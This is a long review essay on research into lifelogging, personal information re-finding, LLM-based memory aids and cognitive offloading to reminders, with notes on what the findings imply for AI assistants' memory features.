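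The pictures' effect on knowing lasted longer than their effect on remembering. The number of "know" events that students added after seeing their own pictures stayed about the same for four months, while the number they added after seeing a stranger's pictures fell. The difference between these trends was significant (p < 0.006), although the overall advantage of their own pictures narrowly missed significance. So a record seems to remain useful for working out what happened even if it stops bringing the experience back. An assistant that answers questions about the past mainly supplies this kind of knowledge.

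### Two weeks of pictures

Kalnikaite, Sellen and colleagues (2010), in *Now let me see where I was*, gave people a much bigger record. As Whittaker and colleagues describe it, 18 people wore a SenseCam for two weeks and collected about 4,000 pictures a day. Two months later, the researchers named one of those days and asked the participants what they had done, where they had gone and whom they had met. Participants could browse the pictures for as long as they liked.

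Looking at the pictures made no reliable difference to the number of events people recalled. After the researchers corrected for events that people could have guessed from the images, the averages were 0.46 with the pictures and 0.32 without. With 18 people and scores this low, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the results don't support the idea that a near-complete visual record, with unlimited time to look at it, restores people's memory of a day.

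Pictures did affect the kind of memory people reported. They prompted detailed recollections, whereas location data helped people infer their habits. For example, someone who sees that they were at the same address every Thursday can conclude that they were at choir practice without remembering any of the songs.

Participants blamed the number of pictures and the difficulty of making sense of a whole day from them. An AI assistant could help with both problems by reducing 4,000 pictures to ten or describing the day in a sentence. But this would make it even harder to tell remembering from guessing. Kalnikaite and colleagues had to correct for what people could work out from a picture. Someone who has just read "you had lunch with Mark" can report the lunch confidently without remembering it or working anything out.

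### Looking back the same evening

In the experiments so far, people saw the record while they were trying to remember. People can also use a record to practice remembering. Someone who looks through the day's pictures that evening goes over the events while they are fresh, and may remember them better weeks later.

In *The effects of end-of-day picture review*, Finley, Brewer and Benjamin (2011) had undergraduates wear a SenseCam for five days. On two of the evenings, the students watched a random selection of that day's pictures. The researchers tested their memory one, three and eight weeks later with six measures. The two most informative were how strongly students recognised a picture, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they recalled when they saw one. Students did better on both for the days they had reviewed. It made little difference whether the sensors or a timer had triggered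 the pictures.

These results are encouraging for a daily summary, but both measures involved showing people a picture during the test, so the results don't establish that an evening review helps someone without one. A longer account also isn't necessarily more accurate.

*Pixel Memories* (Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a product. For a month, 11 people wore a Narrative Clip camera, and software turned each day's pictures into a time-lapse video of less than a minute, which the researchers hoped would work as a "daily memory pill". To protect participants' privacy, the researchers never looked at the pictures and instead had software check participants' answers against the camera and location data.

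The videos made no significant difference to how much people remembered or how accurately. The software picked out events that people had forgotten, including some they considered important, but seeing these events did not bring the memories back. The participants also overestimated the accuracy of their memories more than 75% of the time, and the videos did not change their confidence. Eleven people are again too few to rule out a small benefit. But even a summary that picks the right event may not help someone remember it, and people this sure of their memories will not often think to check them against a record.

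A summary also leaves things out, which can affect what people remember. In an experiment reported in *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018), people toured a campus and learned about several objects at each location. They then saw photos of half the objects from half the locations, and tried to name each one and recall a comment about it. Later, given only the names of the locations, they recalled more of the objects they had practised. But they recalled fewer of the other objects from those locations than of objects from locations they had not reviewed. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting, and Cinel and colleagues found it again in a second experiment.

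If the same thing happened with an assistant, a recap of three decisions from a meeting could make a fourth harder to recall. There is little evidence for this so far. Elagroudy and colleagues checked whether their summaries harmed memory, including by narrowing it to what the video showed, and found no harm. The campus experiment also differs from a recap in two ways. Objects on a campus tour matter less to people than their own meetings, and Cinel's participants had to retrieve the answers, whereas someone reading a recap only has to read. An assistant that quizzes its user about the day would therefore be closer to that experiment than one that sends a summary.

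### Older adults, and a check on the facts

Memory for the details of events declines with age, so older people might gain more from a record. Mair, Poirier and Conway (2017), in *Supporting older and younger adults’ memory for recent everyday events*, tested this with events that people had chosen from their own lives. Two weeks later, SenseCam pictures helped both age groups recall more, by a similar amount. Pictures in their original order helped slightly more than shuffled ones. But the older adults remembered these events as well as the younger ones even without pictures, so there was no age-related deficit for the pictures to reduce.

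The same researchers then staged an unfamiliar event. In the first of two experiments in *Memory for staged events* (2019), 18 younger adults and 25 older adults (aged 64 to 83) wore SenseCams as they went through three rooms in small groups. In each room they named flags, guessed the answers to general knowledge questions and solved a practical problem together. Because the researchers had scripted much of the event and filmed the rest, they could check what people later claimed to remember.

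Two weeks later, participants filled in a long questionnaire about each room. They then either looked through their pictures of the room or, in the control condition, spent a few minutes thinking about it, before filling in the questionnaire again. In both age groups, looking at the pictures helped people add more details than thinking about the room did. The younger adults remembered more overall when the groups were matched for IQ and education, and the pictures did not close the gap.

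This is stronger evidence than the student experiment, because everyone had worn a camera throughout and the control condition gave people time to think. It is unclear how many of the extra details came from memory. The count included thoughts and feelings, which a camera can't record, but also objects in the room and the appearance of the person running the tasks. People could have noticed these visual details for the first time in the pictures.

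Pictures can also encourage mistakes. Mair and colleagues describe an experiment by St Jacques, Montgomery and Schacter in which people looked at pictures of a museum they had toured. When the pictures matched the viewpoint and order of the original visit more closely, both older and younger adults correctly recognised more exhibits, but they also falsely recognised more exhibits they had not seen. Elagroudy and colleagues cite a finding by Adams and colleagues that eyewitnesses changed true testimony when they found no photo to support it in the record from their own chest-mounted cameras. An assistant's memory leaves out far more than a camera does, and a user could likewise change a true account of an event because the assistant has no note of it.

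Pictures usually help healthy adults recall somewhat more about recent events, but the gain falls far short of total recall and is not dependable. Mair and colleagues list one study that found no benefit, *SenseCam reminiscence and action recall in memory-unimpaired people* (Seamon, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2014), which tested delayed recall of unusual actions.

### Patients with memory loss

The most dramatic reports come from patients. Narinder Kapur, a neuropsychologist at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, saw a SenseCam prototype in late 2003 and thought it might help people with severe memory impairment. The following year the hospital and Microsoft began a trial with a woman they called Mrs B, who had amnesia after a brain infection. Emma Berry and colleagues published the results in 2007.

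Mrs B wore the camera during events and looked through the pictures at intervals afterwards. According to Hodges and colleagues, she could then describe events from weeks or months earlier, including thoughts and feelings that the pictures did not show. She could still describe them many months after the team had taken the pictures away. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, a review of research on lifelogs, reports that a written diary, used as the comparison, helped her in the short term but not the long term.

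This trial is more informative than many larger ones because Mrs B later had to recall events without the pictures. If she could talk about an event only while looking at the pictures, they might merely have been supplying the facts. Anything she could say without them had to come from her own memory, although by then she might have been remembering the pictures as well as the event.

In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life* (2011), Browne, Berry and colleagues studied another patient, whose impairment was milder. The patient reviewed pictures of recent events over two weeks and, for comparison, followed the same procedure with a written diary. Six months later, the patient recalled twice as many details of the events reviewed with SenseCam as of those reviewed with the diary. The patient's reports suggested that the pictures had triggered genuine recollection.

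Each of these trials involved a single patient, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Each patient presumably used the pictures for some events and the diary for others, and some of those events may have been easier to remember. Microsoft researchers who had developed the camera helped run the trials and write them up. Neither trial is a good basis for predictions about healthy users. The patients went over the same events repeatedly, whereas Sellen's students mostly saw their pictures for a few minutes, and Mrs B had far more to gain than a student who can already recall most of last week.

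The diary results may matter more for AI assistants than the camera results, because an assistant's memory is also mostly text. Sellen and colleagues describe an older experiment with a similar result. Three people tried to recall days at the office up to four weeks later. Computer-written diaries improved their recall, but video clips improved it more. The studies had only one or three participants each, but they consistently hint that text may be a weaker prompt for recollection than pictures.

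Hodges and colleagues don't know why the pictures worked so well for Mrs B. They suggest that at least one of the hundreds of images probably shows a moment when the brain was storing a memory, and that this image brings back the rest. The image often looks trivial to anyone else, so they conclude that patients should see all their pictures. If they are right, a model that keeps only the important parts of a day could easily discard the detail that would have brought back the memory. But Finley's students benefited from a random selection, so people may not need to see everything.

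### Memory aids built on language models

A person with failing memory may not need to recollect an event. A patient who has forgotten how often to take a pill, for example, only needs the right answer. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that people with early memory decline tend to lose recent conversations first, but are still fairly good at acting on a detail once someone supplies it. Several recent systems use language models to supply such answers, but their developers have mostly tested something other than the user's memory.

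Memoro, a 2024 system, gave short spoken answers through a wearable audio device during a conversation. In one mode it inferred, without being asked, what the wearer needed to remember. Jawaid and colleagues report that it raised people's confidence in their recall without making the conversation worse. Confidence is a form of metamemory, a person's judgement of their own memory, and it can rise when accuracy does not. Higher confidence also doesn't show what wearers would remember after taking the device off. Memoro's language model is now several generations old, so its speed and errors are a poor guide to those of current assistants, but the distinction between confidence and memory still applies to them.

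In *Gaze Archive*, Ren and Lu (2025) built smart glasses that save what the wearer is looking at when they double-tap a ring. A language model describes the saved picture and later answers questions about it. Sixteen people compared the glasses with a phone camera in the laboratory. They had to capture a detail from an image on a large screen while listening to a 20-second audio clip. Capturing it took an average of 2.4 seconds with the glasses and 7.6 with the phone, and people found the glasses much less effort to use.

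The paper also reports "visual recall accuracy" of 0.66 for the glasses and 0.73 for the phone, a difference that was not significant. For this score, the software answered questions from the pictures participants had taken and another model graded its answers, so it doesn't measure what the participants remembered. Participants answered questions from their own memory only about the audio clip, to test whether taking the picture had distracted them. They got 84% right with the glasses and 78% with the phone, which was also not a significant difference. Three of them also tried the glasses for ten minutes in a bookshop, but nobody tested what they remembered.

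In a separate test on 50 hand-labelled images, Ren and Lu's system scored only 0.46 out of 1 at its most detailed setting when it answered questions from written descriptions alone. Its accuracy rose above 0.84 when it could also consult stored pictures. The descriptions had often left out the detail that someone later asked about. They came from a small model, and a current one would write better descriptions, but any summary written before the question is known can have the same fault. An assistant can recover a missing detail only if it keeps the original conversation as well as its notes.

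REMORA records conversations through an ordinary phone or browser, with the speakers' consent, and extracts tasks, names, appointments and the places where people put things. It is supposed to answer only from stored records, link to the relevant part of the conversation, and tell the user when there is no record. Jawaid and colleagues argue that this matters more for personal memory than for general knowledge, because a user who has forgotten a conversation can't look it up elsewhere and may act on an invented answer.

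The researchers tested REMORA with ten people who reported memory difficulties. After a short staged conversation, each person asked the system for details from it and also asked about something that had never come up. Direct questions usually retrieved the right record, and short answers were easier to use than long ones. Noise, overlapping speech and questions worded differently from the record caused problems. The researchers did not compare the system with a notebook or unaided memory, and they present these results as observations only. They have also built a set of 250 test questions, 70 of which have no answer in the record, but have not yet reported how often REMORA answers correctly or rightly declines to answer.

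They did measure its transcription, which is far better than iRemember's was. The word error rate was 5.7% for clear read speech, 12.3% for more difficult recordings and about 10% with a mild echo like that of an ordinary room. Almost all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones. Users can notice a gap, but a wrong word can enter the record as a plausible fact. Following a link to the transcript won't reveal the mistake if the transcript is wrong too, whereas iRemember's users could play the original sound.

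Unlike Mrs B's clinicians, neither Ren and Lu nor Jawaid and colleagues tested people's memory after taking the system away. Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could let an assistant keep notes on half of a person's meetings, switch it off a month later, and ask what the person remembers about all the meetings, recorded or not.

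## Field studies of how people find what they have kept

In the memory experiments, a researcher picked a day and asked what had happened on it. In daily life, people have to want something from the past, think of looking for it, and then find it among everything they have kept. Field studies show how often people do this and how well it goes. Most of them cover things people saved on purpose or received, such as photos and emails. These should be easier to find, and more worth finding, than thousands of pictures from an automatic camera.

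### Family photos

Whittaker, Bergman and Clough (2010), in *Easy on that Trigger Dad*, tested whether 18 parents who looked after their family's digital photos could find pictures that mattered to them. In an interview away from the computer, each parent named important family events from more than a year ago that they had photographed. The researchers then asked them to find pictures of three to five of these events, such as a birthday or a child's first day at school. The events were about three years old on average. Parents had no time limit and decided when to give up.

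The parents found the pictures in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61%. Successful searches took about two and a half minutes on average, and failed ones nearly four. In seven of the 28 failures, the parent decided during the search that the pictures must have been on film. Excluding those seven, the success rate was 67%. In the other 21, the parents still believed that the pictures were on their computer or a disc. One parent said it would be easier to give up on seeing them.

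Parents most often blamed their trouble finding pictures on the number they had. They estimated that they deleted 10% of their photos on the camera and 8% when they moved them to the computer, or 17% in all. Most kept the rest in one long list of folders, with names that mixed dates, places and people. Some had spread their pictures over several computers or hard drives. The three parents who systematically used subfolders found more, but three people are too few for a firm conclusion. Parents who gave their folders meaningful names did no better than those who kept the software's default names.

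Few parents had noticed these problems, because they had hardly looked at most of their pictures. All of them preferred to browse thumbnails, and the computer remembered this setting for any folder where they had used it. But during the test, folders kept opening as lists of file names, which suggests that nobody had looked through them since the upload. The parents did sometimes look at old photos, though probably from a small part of the collection. At the time of the interview, an average of 39 days had passed since they last viewed a photo more than a year old.

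Over a decade later, *It's too much for us to handle* (2023) repeated the test with smartphone owners, who had larger collections. They failed to find 71% of the pictures they had moved to folders on a computer, far more than in the original study, but only 29% of those they looked for in a phone app with a timeline, search and face recognition. The higher and lower rates offset each other, so the overall failure rate was about the same as before.

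This is good evidence that software can make a neglected archive usable even if its owner files nothing. But the study didn't randomly assign pictures to the phone or the computer, so those on the computer may have been harder to find for other reasons. It also measured how well people searched when a researcher asked them to, so it doesn't show how often they would search on their own.

Photo apps also hold only part of what people keep. *Smartphones and the Future of Remembering* (Strong and Bakhshi, 2024) reports interviews with 20 iPhone users in London and Paris. Each interview lasted two to three hours, and researchers watched participants' screens as they looked for things. They had saved places in Google Maps, music in YouTube playlists, and articles in open browser tabs. Some used one browser for work and another for school. The longer they had used an app, the more they had stored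 in it and the harder it was to find anything. The study doesn't measure how often searches failed, but it shows that people's saved items are spread across apps, a problem that better photo search can't solve. An assistant with access to several apps could search them all at once.

### Mementos around the house

People may also forget that they have digital keepsakes at all. Whittaker and colleagues (2012) describe a study in which 16 parents gave a tour of their homes and pointed out objects that brought back important memories. All the parents were experienced computer users with large digital collections. Only one of the 159 mementos they chose was digital, a set of maps that a keen cyclist had made.

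When the researchers asked directly about digital mementos, all the parents mentioned photos but at first denied having anything else. With more prompting they remembered videos, emails from friends, and recordings of radio broadcasts. The fact that files are harder to see than ornaments can't fully explain why the parents forgot them, because a quarter of the physical mementos were also out of sight, in places such as drawers and wardrobes. The physical mementos weren't all much older than the files either, since 46% of them related to the past ten years.

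The method probably exaggerated the difference, because people giving a tour of a house naturally point to objects. The study shows that digital keepsakes don't readily come to mind, not that they have no value. More than a quarter of the chosen objects were ordinary things such as cups, clocks and cookery books, which their owners came across in daily life without having to search for them. One woman had kept a broken mug for nearly 20 years because it reminded her of a good period in her career and of her first house.

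The researchers later tried to give digital recordings some of this presence by building a radio that played sounds families had recorded on holiday a year earlier. Twenty-three people from six families tried it. They laughed, told stories and fought over the controls, and interacted more than they did around a computer. But the researchers had arranged the session, so it doesn't show how often a family would choose to turn the radio on.

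### Folders and search

In *Improved search engines and navigation preference in personal information management*, Bergman, Beyth-Marom and colleagues (2008) found that people mostly reached their files through folders and searched mainly when they had forgotten where a file was. They compared older search tools on Windows and Apple computers with much better ones. On average, people estimated that they used folders 56% to 68% of the time and search only 4% to 15% of the time. Better search engines had small and inconsistent effects on these figures, and people who had them did not stop filing. Many designers had expected search to replace folders, because a good search engine spares people from filing things and remembering where they put them.

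These figures rely on people's own estimates, but other evidence supports them. Bergman, Israeli and Benn (2021), in *Why do some people search for their files much more than others?*, cite a 2015 study of computer logs in which people used search for 4.5% of the documents they opened.

One possible reason is that searching interrupts a person's thoughts. Someone searching has to think of a word that appears in the file, while someone clicking through familiar folders only has to recognise the next folder. In *The use of attention resources in navigation versus search* (2012), Bergman, Tene-Rubinstein and Shalom tested this with 62 people on their own computers. Each person heard ten words, retrieved one of their own files, and then repeated as many of the words as they could. They recalled an average of 6.15 words after going through folders and 5.47 after searching.

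Searching also took nearly three times as long, and people forget more words when they wait longer. To rule out the delay as the explanation, the researchers looked at the 27 people whose two retrieval times were within ten seconds of each other. These people still recalled more words after using folders (6.48) than after searching (5.74).

The experiment favoured folders over search. The researchers chose files from each computer's list of recent documents, so participants probably remembered where the files were. They also told participants each file's name but did not let them copy it into the search box, and most people said this made searching somewhat harder than usual. These choices make the speed result hard to interpret. The difference in recall is a little clearer, but it was less than one word.

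A minority of people search much more than the averages suggest. In the 2021 study, seven of the 65 participants estimated that they searched for about half of their files, compared with 10% for everyone else. These seven also scored higher on a test of verbal memory, which may make it easier to think of the right search term. When Bergman and colleagues reanalysed four earlier studies with 1,252 participants, they found a similar minority in each.

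An AI assistant makes searching easier than any of these tools did. It can take a vague description, such as "the letter about the boiler", and work out which words the document is likely to contain. The old preference for folders is so only weak evidence that people won't ask an assistant to find things. But the 2008 study shows that a search tool can improve a great deal without changing people's habits, especially when they already know where most of their files are.

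### Email

Jones, Wenning and Bruce (2014), in *How Do People Re-find Files, Emails and Web Pages?*, watched 17 people look for items they had seen two to four weeks earlier and had expected to need again. The participants tried search first for 42% of emails but only 6% of files. For web pages, they often typed the start of an address and let the browser complete it.

Participants eventually found 93% of the files, 88% of the emails and 84% of the web pages. The parents found a much smaller share of their photos, but they were looking for pictures several years old. A few weeks is too short a time for someone to forget how they organise their files.

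The difference between files and email makes sense, because people decide where to put a file, whereas emails arrive in one long list. Each email also comes with a sender, a date and usually a subject, all of which can be searched.

Sorting emails into folders seems to bring little benefit. *Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (2011) recorded more than 85,000 attempts by 345 long-term users to find old messages. People who had created complex folders relied on them, but this took extra effort and did not make them more successful. Search helped people find messages, and so did threading, which groups a message with its replies. The most common method was scrolling through the list.

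Scrolling works well enough because people mostly return to recent messages. *The Lifetime of Email Messages* (Alrashed, Awadallah and Dumais, 2018) analysed four months of work email from 100,000 users, who performed about 800 million actions. About a third of the emails received more than one visit. The median gap between visits was 18 minutes, while the average was 64 hours because a few gaps were very long. The researchers counted a revisit whenever someone came back to a message after touching another one, so many revisits were just people working through their inbox.

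They also asked 395 Microsoft employees about the last time they had gone back to an email, and got a different impression. More than half of these emails had arrived over a week before, so the employees evidently didn't count returning to a message after 18 minutes as going back to it. They mostly wanted practical things, such as instructions, a document or the answer to a question. Most (72%) had used search, and almost all (95.5%) had found the message, nearly half of them in under a minute.

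About 62% said that when they first read the email, they expected to return to it. Even so, 38.5% did nothing to make it easier to find and relied on search instead. This would have been risky with the family photos, but it is sensible when search nearly always works.

### Lecture recordings

Students have a clearer reason than most people to consult a record, since they know they will have to write coursework. Whittaker and colleagues built two systems that recorded lectures and linked the audio to notes or photos that students took at the time. Students could click on a note to hear what the lecturer was saying when they wrote it.

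The researchers tested the systems in field trials and a laboratory study with 98 students. Students used the recordings heavily in the field trials, which ran over two years of a university course. Use rose in the four weeks when coursework was due, and in one of those weeks they opened recordings 193 times. Students who used the system more also got higher final grades, even after the researchers controlled for ability and native language. But hard-working students may both replay lectures and get better grades, so the correlation doesn't show that the recordings helped.

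A quiz on earlier lectures, given to 35 students, provides more direct evidence. Students scored higher when they could consult recordings of the lectures than when they had only handouts and their own notes, or only their memories. So they could find answers in the recordings during the quiz. The quiz did not test whether they would later remember more without the recordings.

In a further trial with 25 students, some versions of the system showed which passages classmates had replayed most, with popular photos enlarged and popular notes in bold red. Students hardly used the plain versions, where sessions averaged 10.9 seconds, compared with 462.1 seconds for the versions with highlighting. In the second half of the trial, students who used photos to find a passage always chose ones that someone had already opened.

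Students used plain recordings a lot in the earlier trials, so the 10.9 seconds doesn't mean they had no use for them. The 25 students seem to have had access to both kinds, and they chose the one that marked where to look. They may also have been following other students, since a large photo attracts clicks whether or not it marks an important passage.

Grades correlated with use of the highlighted versions (r = 0.51) but not significantly with use of the plain ones (r = 0.21). With only 25 students, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

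Highlighting worked in this trial because a whole class needed the same material for the same coursework. No such group studies a person's family photos or private messages, so an assistant would have to guess what matters from one user's behaviour.

### Too much work, or too little need?

Bell's case does not show whether people neglect their records because using them is too much work or because they seldom need anything from the past. An assistant that searches the records on the user's behalf removes most of the work, but it does not make the user need them more often.

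The amount of work it takes to find a record affects whether people succeed and which tools they choose. Smartphone owners found many more photos with modern software than in computer folders, and students preferred recordings that pointed them to a passage. People are also less likely to consult a record when they are confident they can remember without it.

But difficulty does not fully explain why the parents had left so many photo folders unopened. They had expected to find their pictures easily and were surprised and upset when they couldn't, so they can't have avoided searching because they knew it would be hard. They had little spare time, which would have discouraged even an easy search, but more likely they rarely had a reason to look for a particular old picture.

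Need also explains when the students used their recordings, since use rose whenever coursework was due. People return to a record constantly when it contains something they need for a current task, as they do with work email. Alrashed and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of web search, in which 39% of queries were attempts to find something the person had seen before. So people often need things from their past, mostly the recent past.

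The two explanations also overlap. Someone may be curious enough about what they ordered at a restaurant last year to spend five seconds asking an assistant, but not to spend four minutes scrolling through photos.

*OmniQuery* (Li, Zhang and Ma, 2024) measured this hidden demand with a diary study. For a month, participants wrote down any question they really wanted to ask about their past photos, screenshots and videos, with no quota and whether or not they could find the answer. Twenty-nine people recorded 299 questions, an average of about ten each, or one every three days. One person recorded 25 and another only three.

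About three quarters of the questions needed more context than a description of a single picture provides. One example was what meat someone had ordered on their last visit to a particular Japanese barbecue restaurant. Older photo search could not have answered many of these questions. The researchers then built a system to answer them, and ten people who tried it on their own pictures rated 71.5% of its answers correct. A current model would probably do better.

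Ten questions a month is a small fraction of what most people ask a search engine. The true figure could be lower, because half of the people who signed up were already active recorders of their own lives, and keeping a diary of questions may have prompted some that they would not otherwise have thought of. It could also be higher, because seven people stopped writing down questions after the first week.

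### How often people ask assistants about their own past

Recent studies have begun counting these questions in real use. Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, gave 40 people an AI diary companion called Luke for four months, from November 2025 to February 2026. Participants had to use it for at least an hour a month but could write about anything. The researchers used a language model to search all 1,872 sessions for explicit references to earlier conversations, and people then checked the results.

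They found 147 such moments, in about 3.5% of sessions. Users directly asked whether Luke remembered something in only 11 of them, or about one in every thousand user messages. Much more often, they mentioned something again with a phrase such as "as I mentioned before" (62 times). These users treated their past conversations as shared background more often than as an archive to consult.

The researchers also randomly varied how much of the past Luke could draw on in each session. Giving it more than a summary of earlier conversations made no detectable difference to user satisfaction. This suggests that, for this kind of conversation, a complete record adds little that users notice. It doesn't show that memory is useless, because every version had the summary.

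The count misses cases where a user relied on Luke's memory without saying so. Users could also read summaries of their earlier conversations before each session, which may have answered some of their questions. In addition, people usually open a diary to write about today.

A wearable assistant produced a higher figure. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected smart glasses to an AI agent that could see what the wearer saw and carry out tasks. Four of the researchers used it for an average of about 14 days each and logged 555 interactions. They classed 12% of these as recall, or just over one per person per day, and 19% as shopping. But the four had built the system, as Bell had built his, and used it for less than three weeks, so the novelty may not have worn off.

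Some people ask about earlier conversations even when the assistant has no access to them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who forgot an instruction they had given the model and asked it to remind them. Another wanted to finish some code that "you and i were working on earlier". A third asked whether the model remembered their last conversation and, when told it did not, moved on to a new task. These examples can't show how common such requests are, but the first two involve work that people wanted to continue, much like the emails that employees went back to.

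People will therefore probably ask assistants about their past more often than they searched lifelogs, though mostly about recent and practical matters. Questions about something from ten years ago are likely to remain rare, even if the answer occasionally matters a lot to the person asking. But Luke brought up an earlier conversation unprompted 66 times, six times as often as users asked what it remembered.

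## Experiments on when people hand remembering to a device

Field studies can measure how often people return to a record, but they seldom show what those people would have remembered without it. Laboratory experiments can measure both, so they can test whether people turn to a device when they need one. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on a note, a phone or anything else outside the head to reduce mental work.

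### Notes, recordings and unaided memory

In 2007 Vaiva Kalnikaite and Steve Whittaker read 25 people stories that lasted about three minutes each and sounded like the news an old friend might tell after several years apart. The listeners relied on memory alone for some stories and had help for others from pen and paper, a dictaphone, or ChittyChatty, a program on a handheld computer that linked recorded speech to handwritten notes, as the lecture systems did.

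The researchers asked questions about the stories on the same day, a week later and a month later. Some questions asked for an exact detail, such as how many first prizes a couple's dogs had won, and others only for the gist. People first rated how confident they were that they could answer without the tool, then chose whether to use it.

The more confident people were, the less they used the tool. Whittaker and colleagues report a correlation of −0.50, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The dictaphone and ChittyChatty both held every word, but people used ChittyChatty more because it took them to the right passage faster. One participant told Kalnikaite that the dictaphone was completely accurate, if you could be bothered with it. People used their paper notes about as often as the dictaphone, even though the notes left things out.

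People who trusted their memories did well on the first day. After that, answers from memory were less accurate than answers from the tools, although people presumably relied on memory mostly when they felt sure of it. Answers from paper notes stayed accurate for a week but not for a month. People's confidence in their memories was therefore some indication of whether they needed help, but not a reliable one.

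These results suggest that people will often consult an assistant when they are unsure, because it can answer in seconds, and that they will settle for its answer rather than open the original conversation to check.

### The price of a reminder

The 2007 experiment concerned the past, but Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, and his colleagues have studied how people decide whether to set reminders for things they intend to do. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work, most of which uses a simple computer task.

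Participants drag numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on the screen. If a circle first appears in the colour of one of the other sides, the participant should drag it to that side when its turn comes. The participant can keep this instruction in mind or set a reminder by moving the circle next to the correct side straight away, like leaving a parcel by the front door to remember it in the morning.

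In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) let participants rely on memory and earn 10 points for each special circle they got right, or use reminders and earn fewer points per circle. The number of points earned with reminders changed from trial to trial. On some trials the computer chose the method for them, which allowed the researchers to measure their accuracy with each.

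A person whose accuracy is *a* with memory alone and *b* with reminders earns an average of 10*a* points per circle using memory, and *rb* using reminders at a rate of *r* points. The person therefore earns more with reminders when *r* is greater than 10*a*/*b*.

Suppose someone gets 60% of the circles right from memory and 96% with reminders. Their threshold is 10 × 0.60 / 0.96, or 6.25 points. If the offer is 6 points, they should use memory, because they would average 6 points per circle that way and 5.76 with reminders. If the offer is 7, they should use reminders, which would bring their average to 6.72. Someone who gets only 40% right from memory should accept reminders for any offer above about 4.2 points.

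Most experiments of this kind find that people choose reminders even when they would score more points without them. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), 82 people who had no training should have switched to reminders when these were worth an average of 6.66 points, but they switched at 5.06, a bias of 1.60 points. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* found a smaller average bias of 0.52 points among 600 people, and that people with more compulsive traits set fewer reminders.

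This mistake loses few points, because the two options are worth almost the same near the threshold. If someone with the average accuracy of Ngai and Gilbert's untrained group accepted reminders at 6 points, they would earn 5.8 points per circle instead of 6.5.

Using more reminders than necessary may not be a mistake outside the laboratory. A participant who accepts 6 points instead of 10 to use reminders gives up 40% of the reward for each circle, whereas setting an alarm takes a few seconds, a far smaller loss than missing a dose of medicine. In the 2020 experiments, people forgot about 45% of their intentions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Because reminders help so much and take so little effort, setting too many is usually safer than setting too few. Setionago (2026) reports in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* that reminders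 may also give people less chance to learn to remember unaided, a possible drawback that the points don't measure.

### Underconfidence, effort and habit

People set too many reminders partly because they underrate their own memories. Before the main task, Ngai and Gilbert's untrained group predicted that they would get 47% of the circles right from memory, but they got 65%. Using the predicted figure in the formula instead of the real one gives a threshold of about 4.9 points, close to the 5.06 at which they actually switched. On average, they switched at about the right point for the memories they thought they had.

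Averages can match by coincidence, but other experiments changed people's confidence directly. In one reviewed by Gilbert and colleagues, researchers described the same level of performance either as "excellent work" or as leaving "room for improvement". Praise made people more confident and less inclined to use reminders, but did not improve their memory. Boldt and Gilbert's *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* found that less confident people set more reminders even when nobody had told them they could.

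People aren't always underconfident, though. *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle* reports an experiment with the same kind of task in which people's predictions matched their accuracy, about 60% from memory and 96% with reminders. Underconfidence also doesn't fully explain why people overuse reminders. People who received both praise and easy practice trials became overconfident, yet they still used reminders more than they should have.

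These people may simply have wanted to avoid the effort of remembering. Sachdeva and Gilbert tested this by paying participants according to their score, reasoning that money makes people more willing to exert themselves. Payment reduced the bias but did not remove it. Setting a reminder also takes effort, and Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found that people set fewer reminders when setting them took more physical effort. An assistant that accepts a spoken sentence makes reminders easier to set, so people will probably set more.

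Habit also affects whether people use reminders. Scarampi and Gilbert had some people use reminders and others rely on their own memory, then let everyone choose. People tended to stay with the method they had started with. If this also happens over months, people who start using an assistant's memory because it is on by default will tend to keep relying on it.

Some of the people who need reminders most may set too few. In one experiment, adults aged 65 to 84 remembered less than younger adults but overestimated how well they would do. They set only slightly more reminders than the younger adults and still did worse. In a second experiment, older adults were neither underconfident nor biased for or against reminders, so overconfidence may depend on the task.

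*Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory* (Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. Among 268 people, those who could hold less in mind at once carried out fewer intentions from memory. But they chose reminders more often, and the difference in intentions carried out disappeared when everyone could use reminders.

### Feedback and advice

If people misjudge their memories, telling them how well they did should help them choose when to use reminders. In the first attempt, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert had people predict their score before each of nine practice trials, then told them whether they had guessed too high or too low. Their predictions improved, but they still used too many reminders.

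Ngai and Gilbert tried again with a more sensitive version of the task and a small bonus for the top-scoring half. Five practice trials with predictions and feedback halved the bias, from 1.60 points to 0.81. In a second experiment with 416 people, they found a similar benefit, but making predictions without feedback did not help. The first experiment's effect was modest, and the trained group still set too many reminders. The researchers tested people right after the training and on the same task, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last or carry over to appointments and errands.

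Direct advice worked better. When Gilbert and colleagues told participants which option was likely to earn them more, the bias disappeared. To give this advice, the researchers had to know how accurate each person was with and without reminders, information an assistant rarely has.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback about their own ability also reduces how much they offload to AI assistants. But offloading less helps only people who were offloading too much, and the overconfident older adults needed to offload more.

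### Future plans and past events

Reminders for future plans have much stronger experimental support than records of past events. Looking through SenseCam pictures helped healthy adults recall a little more, and sometimes made no reliable difference, whereas reminders cut forgetting from about 45% to 5%. Reminders also address a common problem, since forgotten intentions accounted for 50% to 70% of everyday memory failures in diary studies cited by Gilbert and colleagues.

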